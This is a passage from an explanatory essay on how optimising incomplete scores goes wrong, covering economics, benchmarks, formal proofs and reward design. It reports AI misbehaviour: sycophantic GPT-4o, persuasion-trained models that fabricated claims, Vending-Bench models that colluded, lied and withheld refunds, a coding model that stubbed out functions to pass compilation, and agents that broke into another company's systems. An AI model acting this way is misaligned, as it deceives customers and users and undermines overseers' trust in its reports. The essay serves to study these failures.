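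### A theorem about incomplete scores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's score depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps changing the world until its score approaches the highest level the resources allow.

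However low a level of utility someone names, the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below it, if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
- At least one unscored attribute can fall low enough.

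The result holds for any continuous score that rises with each attribute it includes, and for any method of optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, the robot can maximise some incomplete score while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The two versions of the effort example differ in the second condition. With square roots, the benefit from the unscored job can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 29 percent, whereas with logarithms the benefit can fall without limit.

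Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5, none can fall below zero, and the designers score only revenue and engagement quality. Maximising the score raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero. The score rises from 10 to 14.14 and utility falls from 20 to 14.14, the same percentage changes as in the effort example. Scoring a different pair wouldn't help, because the system would then neglect the other two.

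The theorem covers a system that pursues one fixed score for as long as it takes, but doesn't estimate how long that is. A real company may run out of money, customers or legal permission much earlier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper, cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among those who have discussed limiting how strongly a system optimises. In the effort example, stopping at 75/25 would achieve more than half of the possible gain in score with less than an eighth of the loss. But someone has to know when to stop, and they can't work that out from the score.

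Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep changing the score so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. They prove that this works if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. People must also know the state of the unscored attributes to decide what to add.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and preferred a fixed salary.

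Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the opponents would be right. One of their examples is a builder renovating a home, who divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which the owner can't. The builder's pay is

pay = fixed amount + a × measured punctuality

In the model, the job is worthless to the owner without any attention to detail, and the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If a is positive, attention to detail costs the builder part of the bonus, so the builder neglects detail and the job becomes worthless. If a is negative, the builder neglects punctuality. If a is zero, the builder has no financial reason to prefer either and will divide the time as the owner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is measurable and valuable.

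The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete with it for attention. This may explain why home renovation contracts rarely include rewards or penalties for timing, although delays are common. Such clauses are normal in commercial building, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. But the parts of a job don't always compete. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, rewarding the first encourages both.

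A fixed wage works in this model because the builder has other reasons to do decent work. A program trained from scratch on a score alone, like the one that drove the boat in circles in CoastRunners, has nothing comparable, and a constant reward would teach it nothing. Language models are in between because they start a new task with habits from earlier training, including some tendency to tell the truth. Training on a new score might weaken those habits.

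### Sales, votes and social media

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this happens when language models compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

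The score was how often the audience chose the trained model's message over the original model's. It did not measure truthfulness, although the models were instructed to be truthful. El and Zou had GPT-4o check messages from before and after training for several problems. The table gives some results for the variant.

| Task and model | Win rate against original | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
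| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The problem became more common in five of the six rows. In one sales pitch, a trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone material" of a watch case whose description doesn't mention silicone. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that the model had made this up.

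Most of the changes are small, and some may be noise. Three runs of the check on the original Llama model's sales pitches found misrepresentation in 1.8, 2.5 and 2.5 percent of them, so 2.6 percent after training is not a clear increase. Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media is much too large to be noise. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are choices by simulated shoppers.

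The results also depend on how the audience is described. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. The gain in persuasiveness also held with real people, who preferred the trained model's product description to the original Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent.

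El and Zou note that real customers might be harder to fool because they can look things up. A buyer can also return a case that isn't made of the advertised material. If the seller's score subtracted returns, it would include part of the harm, but there is no equivalent of a return for a false campaign promise or an inflated death toll.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this.

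The update added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

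The people who gave the score were also the people at risk. A user might give a thumbs-up to an answer that justifies an angry letter, and a week later regret sending it. The thumbs-up records only the first reaction, so like an early proxy, it misses the later regret.

OpenAI discovered the problem within days by watching how people used the model, which gives some support to judging by results. But the change was conspicuous, and OpenAI could return to the old version. A slower change in users' judgment would have been harder to notice. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns like these even when the user tests look good, which gives more weight to people's judgment before a release. OpenAI's explanation of the problem is an early assessment and doesn't report how many users were harmed.

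### Doctors on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen. An obvious score for such a tool is the share of examinations in which a doctor using it finds at least one adenoma. This score doesn't measure how using the tool affects the doctor's ability to find adenomas without it.

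Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the tool was on. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
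|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection with the tool was 3.1 percentage points lower than in the months before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for patients' age, sex and other factors. Someone who compared only the last two rows would conclude that the tool raised detection by 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such tools, because the doctors working without AI in those trials may have come to rely on it.

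The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is statistically significant, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and the mix of patients changed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warns in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors may have influenced the result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring sign.

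So it remains uncertain whether the tool made these doctors worse, but nobody could have investigated this using only data from AI-assisted examinations.

### A year of selling snacks

In the cases so far, the score didn't measure the harm. In business, harming someone can also raise the score directly. For example, a seller who keeps a $3.50 refund owed to a customer has $3.50 more than if they had paid it.

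Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, chooses stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. It is scored on the money it has at the end. In the second version, the score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Inc. reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,478. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 had colluded on prices, lied to suppliers and lied to customers about refunds. According to Futurism, in a version with several competing machines, it helped form a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

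Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, though less often, and had given up the other deceptive practices. It also made less money, possibly for reasons other than honesty. At its highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning text as its predecessor, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiation, falsely telling a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation.

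TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Its competitors were not always honest either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

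No real customer lost money in these tests, and a model might treat a simulation as a game in which bluffing is normal. TechRepublic points out that Opus 5 wouldn't necessarily behave this way in a live business. But Andon Labs discovered the lies by examining what the models had done. An owner who looked only at the final balances would have missed the lies and hired Opus 5.

Some AI systems have harmed outsiders while working towards a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a scored evaluation, as METR reported in August.

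### Can people add the harm to the score?

Once people know about a harm, they can often measure it and include it in the score. Andon Labs could subtract unpaid refunds from the final balance, and OpenAI has said it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model. In the effort example, adding √y to the score makes 50/50 the best split for the system too. However, people can add only the harms they have thought of. El and Zou suggest checking for deception during training, but say that no set of checks can cover every kind of bad behaviour.

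A more ambitious idea is to penalise side effects without listing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave every unscored attribute unchanged, so any gain in its score is a real gain. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Such a rule also blocks good trade-offs. In the effort example, a system that starts at 10/90 can't move to 50/50 if it isn't allowed to reduce y.

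Around 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a less rigid penalty, which they called *attainable utility preservation*. Designers give the system a set of extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and the system estimates how well it could achieve each of them. It loses reward whenever an action changes those abilities, compared with doing nothing:

penalised reward = reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve the extra goals

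The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is based on the idea that breaking something usually changes what a system could do next, even if nobody has told the system that the thing matters.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 for crossing a room, or 11 if it takes a shortcut that breaks a vase. It also has ten extra goals, one of which requires the vase. Breaking the vase reduces its ability to achieve that goal from 20 to 0, an average change of 2 across the ten goals. With a penalty weight λ of 1, the shortcut is worth 11 − 2 = 9, so the robot goes around. With λ = 0.1, the shortcut is worth 10.8, so the robot breaks the vase. If λ is very large, the robot may do almost nothing. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, where it prevented several kinds of side effect that nobody had listed.

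Any penalty on change needs a *baseline*, the state of the world that people compare the result with. The obvious choices all have drawbacks:

- The world as it was at the start: the system then pays for changes that other people make, so it has an incentive to prevent them. A household robot might stop someone from eating the last slice of cake.
- The world as it would have been without the AI: Armstrong and Levinstein proposed this in 2017, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. People have to estimate a world that never existed, and the system can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work. If a medical system cures a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient's survival counts as a change.
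- The world if the system does nothing at this moment: attainable utility preservation uses this baseline. It avoids the previous two problems, but doing nothing is not always harmless. For a system driving a car, it could mean a crash, so the penalty would discourage ordinary steering.

In the Polish colonoscopy data, the choice of baseline determines whether the AI tool appears to help or harm. Detection with the tool was 2.9 percentage points higher than among unaided doctors in the same months, but this comparison leaves out any loss of skill the tool had caused. Compared with the months before the tool arrived, detection was 3.1 points lower, though the suspended screening programme may have contributed to that fall.

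## Which real tasks are enough like games?

We can judge the results of some tasks without choosing a baseline or asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI system reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the system found them or what its goals are.

An answer that people can check is in one respect better evidence than a win at Go. KataGo's wins showed only that it could beat the opponents it had met, and a new opponent then exposed a serious weakness. No new opponent can change the fact that 83 × 97 = 8,051. One check is enough to confirm it, whereas an Elo rating requires many games. Judging AI by its results works very well when answers can be checked this way, and much valuable work is at least partly of this kind.

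### Wei's five conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei starts, like Leike, from the idea that work is often easier to check than to do, but he also gives examples of the opposite. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

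People can make checking easier by preparing for it. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a programmer with thorough tests can check code without reading it. Someone still has to write the key or the tests.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
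2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. People can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

He thinks this is because a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and quick, reliable scores allow more of them. He also says that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it meets those conditions. Few popular benchmarks therefore include tasks that are hard to check, so AI's record on benchmarks is weak evidence about how it will do on such tasks.

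Wei's conditions cover most of the checklist of game features but leave out a list of permitted moves and a closed board, which is reasonable because he is asking what AI will learn to do, not when people should trust it. His fourth condition, that the score closely tracks quality, partly makes up for this by ruling out scores that omit something important. However, a score can meet this condition at first and stop meeting it once a system optimizes hard for it, as the points in CoastRunners probably did.

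The table compares four kinds of task with the full checklist. A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them afterwards.

| Feature | Formal proof | Code with a test suite | Algorithm search | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win condition | Yes: the checker accepts the proof | Yes: every test passes | Yes: the result beats the best known one | Yes: a formula compares forecasts with events |
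| Listed moves | Yes: the rules of logic | No: code can do anything the computer allows | Partly: it depends on the limits in the checker | Yes: forecasters submit probabilities |
| Agreement | Yes, about validity | Yes about the test results, less often about the code | Yes, about the measurement | Usually, if the question is clear |
| Closed board | Yes, if people only want to know whether the statement is true | No | Often in mathematics, rarely in working software | No |
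| Early end | Yes | Yes for the tests, but faults may appear years later | Yes | Only for events that happen soon |
| Cheap repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but organisers can ask many questions at once |
| Little luck | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |

### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that found the new way to multiply matrices, uses a language model to propose programs. A separate checking program scores what each one produces, and the best programs become the starting point for further proposals. Wei calls this a very clever form of guess-and-check. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The checker confirms that none of the 11 overlap or stick out, then measures the outer hexagon.

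Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and fell short in the other eight. The team also noticed that AlphaEvolve did better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this". They don't know why, but whether a given packing of hexagons is valid doesn't depend on the prompt.

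The score doesn't show whether a better solution exists. On the 36 problems where AlphaEvolve matched the record, the record may be the best possible, or people and AlphaEvolve may both have missed a better solution. The checker also has to be correct. If it rounds its measurements and misses tiny overlaps, the search may find a packing that appears to break the record but doesn't quite fit.

Wei notes that AlphaEvolve can be seen as "overfitting" to a single problem, which normally means learning something that won't work elsewhere. He doesn't mind, because people want the solution to that problem. But a new record for hexagons is therefore little evidence of how AlphaEvolve would do on a different problem. People have to check the next answer too, which is fine as long as they're able to check it.

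### A million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. He estimates that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days in May 2026 for about $165,000. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the rewrite added more than a million lines.

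Sumner read a lot of the code, but one person can't carefully read a million lines in 11 days, so he relied heavily on Bun's existing tests. These could run on both the old and new versions because they were written in a third language. On Linux, the 60,624 tests contained almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code once every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

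The port seems to have gone well. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and is 2 to 5 percent faster. In one demonstration, it used 609 megabytes of memory where the old version used 6,745. Anthropic has shipped it in its programming tool Claude Code since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so his account is not independent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found convincing signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that people are using it but not that it is better.

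Sumner also lists 19 known cases where something that worked before the port broke afterwards, all of which his team has fixed. One involved a safety check containing an instruction that added a file to a list. In Zig, that instruction always ran. The Rust version omitted the whole check from the release build, so the debugging build worked but the one for users sometimes failed. In another case, the model left in a placeholder that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

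An intermediate score also caused trouble. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, meaning that the computer could turn them into a working program, the model began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this specification gaming within hours. He judged the work as well as the test results, reading some of the code himself and having other copies of the model review every change, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

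Unlike most programming jobs, this port began with an old version of Bun that already showed what the new one should do in almost any situation. People who want a new program have to decide that first, and the blogger Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. Sumner's experience is therefore a good reason to try another port with equally thorough tests, but a weaker reason to let the model design something new. Passing tests is also limited evidence of quality, since METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed a benchmark's tests.

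### Seven hundred mathematics papers

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing claimed progress by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. Many of the manuscripts are hard even for specialists to follow. One mathematician could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

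Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. People have strong grounds to believe the formal statements of those results even if nobody understands the arguments. For the other results, they have to trust the model or wait for experts to read the papers.

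Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

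For the unchecked results, it matters how often the model failed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If the model solved 300 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2 percent of the other 3,700, there would be 74 wrong proofs, and about one in five of the convincing results would be false. The 300 and the 2 percent are invented, but they show how a small error rate can make a large share of the convincing results false when most attempts fail. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Failures don't matter for a proof that passes a reliable checker, because the proof is valid however many other attempts failed.

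OpenAI has released even less about a more recent claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in late October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, so for now others can judge the claim only from the announcement.

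### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true because there are no such numbers. If someone had meant to write about odd primes, the proof would be valid but the statement would be useless to them.

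The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to read, which is a large part of Lean's value. They also have to read any new definitions the statement uses, because a mistake in a definition can change what the statement means. And they have to check that the proof doesn't add assumptions or use Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author leave a step unproved.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that

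p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and anyone who took this as confirmation of the original proof would have been wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives up to order m + 4 of another function. The matching Lean code uses derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves a weaker bound, and its argument is somewhat different.

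Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So people can have good reason to believe the theorem and still be unsure about the paper that explains it. That doubt matters to mathematicians because they want to reuse the ideas in a proof as well as its conclusion.

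Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating ambiguous mathematical writing faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out an expert checking a particular translation.

Lean also doesn't assess whether a result is important or who deserves credit for it. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs. Scientific American reports that experts say two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People can sometimes provide what Lean's check leaves out. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, OpenAI says, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

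### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting has a clear score too, but much more luck. A common choice is the Brier score,

score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

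(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first part is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters can expect to do best by giving the probability they believe. This discourages exaggeration, though a prize for first place can weaken the effect, because a forecaster who needs an unusually good score to win may prefer to exaggerate and hope to get lucky.

The luck makes it slow to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose each event has a 50 percent chance of happening. One forecaster always says 50 percent and another always says 60. Their average scores differ by only 0.01, while luck typically shifts the difference on a single question by 0.1. The formula used for Elo ratings then gives

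n = (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 780 questions

The events also have to be independent, so 780 questions about one election would not be enough.

A forecasting tournament can include only questions that people will be able to settle. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* contrasts whether it rains in your city tomorrow, which a court could establish, with whether you feel discouraged, which it couldn't. If a system forecasts that a tax cut would create 50,000 jobs and the government rejects the cut, organisers can't score that forecast either. A good record on elections is therefore some reason to trust a system about the next election, but much less reason to let it choose the winner's tax policy.

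### When the score itself is wrong

Winning a game of chess just means meeting the conditions in the rules, so the rules can't be wrong about who won. But a benchmark's answer key is supposed to match the correct answers, and the people who write it can make mistakes.

The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes such a case from October 2025. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. He was relying on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful research, but the manager had treated Bloom's list as a score and counted the published solutions as ten new discoveries.

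Benchmarks built to measure AI have errors too. OpenAI audited two sets of programming problems in 2026 and found faults in both, SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-bench Pro in July. That June, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

Such errors can make a worse system score higher than a better one. A benchmark might have 100 programming problems, ten of which have tests that reject correct code unless it matches the original programmer's solution in some arbitrary detail. A system that solves all 100 correctly but doesn't match those details scores 90. Another system solves only 85 of the 90 sound problems, but its training data included the original solutions to the other ten, and it reproduces them, so it scores 95.

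Errors in an answer key are harder to find when the problems are harder. When a strong system's answer differs from the key, somebody has to work out which one is right, and for the hardest problems only a few people can. If everyone assumes the key is right, the error stays and counts against every system that answers correctly.

### How far does success carry over?

If a system gives the factors of 8,051, a person can check them by multiplying, without having to trust the system. When an answer can't be checked, people have to trust the system that gave it, and its record on checkable tasks may be their only evidence that it is reliable.

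A model that can prove hard theorems has shown that it can sustain long chains of reasoning, which is useful for many other things. But OpenAI's release shows how quickly confidence should drop, even within mathematics. The same model produced both the formalised results and the ones that OpenAI warns could contain errors. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which contains its attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI said it was hard to establish whether such proofs were correct without expert review.

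Wei expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", becoming much better at tasks that are easy to check because those are easier to train on. If he is right, people who judge a system by its results on checkable tasks will tend to overestimate how well it does everything else. The overestimate would be largest for work like public policy, where reliable scores help training least and people have the fewest ways to notice bad advice.

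## What can people do when no score is given?

For work like public policy, people can try to build a score, or they can judge an AI system's plans before anyone carries them out. A score keeps the main advantage of games, which is that nobody has to understand the plan. Judging a plan requires understanding it, but people can do it even when the results can't be measured or would arrive too late.

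### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), propose basing rewards on measurements of the world. David Silver led the research on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error using rewards. They object to the common practice of having an expert judge whether an action is good before anyone sees its effects. They argue that a system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its rater fails to appreciate, as Redmond at first failed to appreciate move 37.

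One option is a *grounded* reward, which depends on what happens after the action. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could depend on exam results. People can supply measurements too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is describing a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting one.

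One measurement rarely covers everything a person wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine several into a single reward. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and the network selects the measurements and their weights. The user also says how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the weights in response. The assistant learns to increase the reward as it changes to suit the user, and a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

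Silver and Sutton write that systems trained in simulators, including the ones that mastered Go, chess and poker, "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards". They expect newer systems to do so, because language models can already operate computers and reason about open-ended problems.

### The fitness assistant and the paint shaker

Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that this leaves the hardest part undone. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of systems trained by reinforcement learning, and he says nobody has yet written down a reward that a very capable system could safely maximise. He tests the proposal on its own example of a fitness assistant. With some invented weights, its reward might be

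reward = thousands of steps per day + 2 × hours of sleep − resting heart rate / 10

A user who walks 6,000 steps, sleeps 7 hours and has a resting heart rate of 70 earns the assistant 6 + 14 − 7 = 13. If the assistant persuades the user to take longer walks, and the figures improve to 9,000 steps, 7.5 hours and 65 beats per minute, the reward rises to 17.5. If it instead attached the step counter to a paint shaker until it registered 40,000 steps, the reward would be 47, but the user would be no fitter. The paint shaker example comes from Byrnes, who adds that a powerful assistant could force the user to exercise, or drug them so that they slept longer.

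Silver and Sutton can answer that the user's feedback would correct this. A user who finds the step counter on a paint shaker will complain, and the network will put less weight on steps. This answer works well for this particular trick because the user sees it at once and loses almost nothing before the correction.

Less obvious tricks are harder to correct. Beta blockers, a type of heart drug, lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. An assistant that encouraged an anxious user to ask for them would raise its reward, and the user might be pleased with the lower heart rate. A running plan could improve all three measurements for years while wearing out the user's knees. Feedback corrects the reward only when the user notices the harm and connects it with the assistant. Satisfied users can instead reinforce the behavior, as they did when their thumbs-up ratings helped make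 GPT-4o sycophantic.

Byrnes makes a related point about the network that chooses the weights. Suppose it can combine 100 measurements in any proportion. If a capable enough system could exploit every combination, switching between them doesn't help, and Byrnes calls the whole set a "100-dimensional snake pit". Using the user's feedback as the final reward doesn't solve the problem either, since the system might get better feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user.

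In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses an imaginary AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He says a system that responded to human distress would change course as soon as the paperclips started to upset people, but adds that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. His argument depends on people becoming distressed while they can still stop the system, and on the system having no easier way to make the signs of distress disappear.

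Byrnes's worst cases involve a system that can outwit its supervisors. He accepts that developers can now switch off a misbehaving system, change its reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once a system can anticipate the correction and plan around it. He is also less worried about today's language models, which get most of their habits from imitating people. So his argument is no reason to reject a fitness assistant with grounded rewards today. But it shows that Silver and Sutton's scheme relies on people recognising a bad result, which is the assumption behind the argument from games.

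### Checklists and AI graders

No instrument measures the quality of an answer to a medical question. For tasks like this, AI developers use a *grader*, a person or program that gives the score when no win condition does. The grader is often another language model with a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain. Each criterion has a weight w, and g is 1 if the grader thinks the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not:

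score = sum of (w × g) / sum of w

An answer that meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 5 scores 0.5.

People can inspect a rubric more easily than a single score out of ten. But the grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examines these two problems separately.

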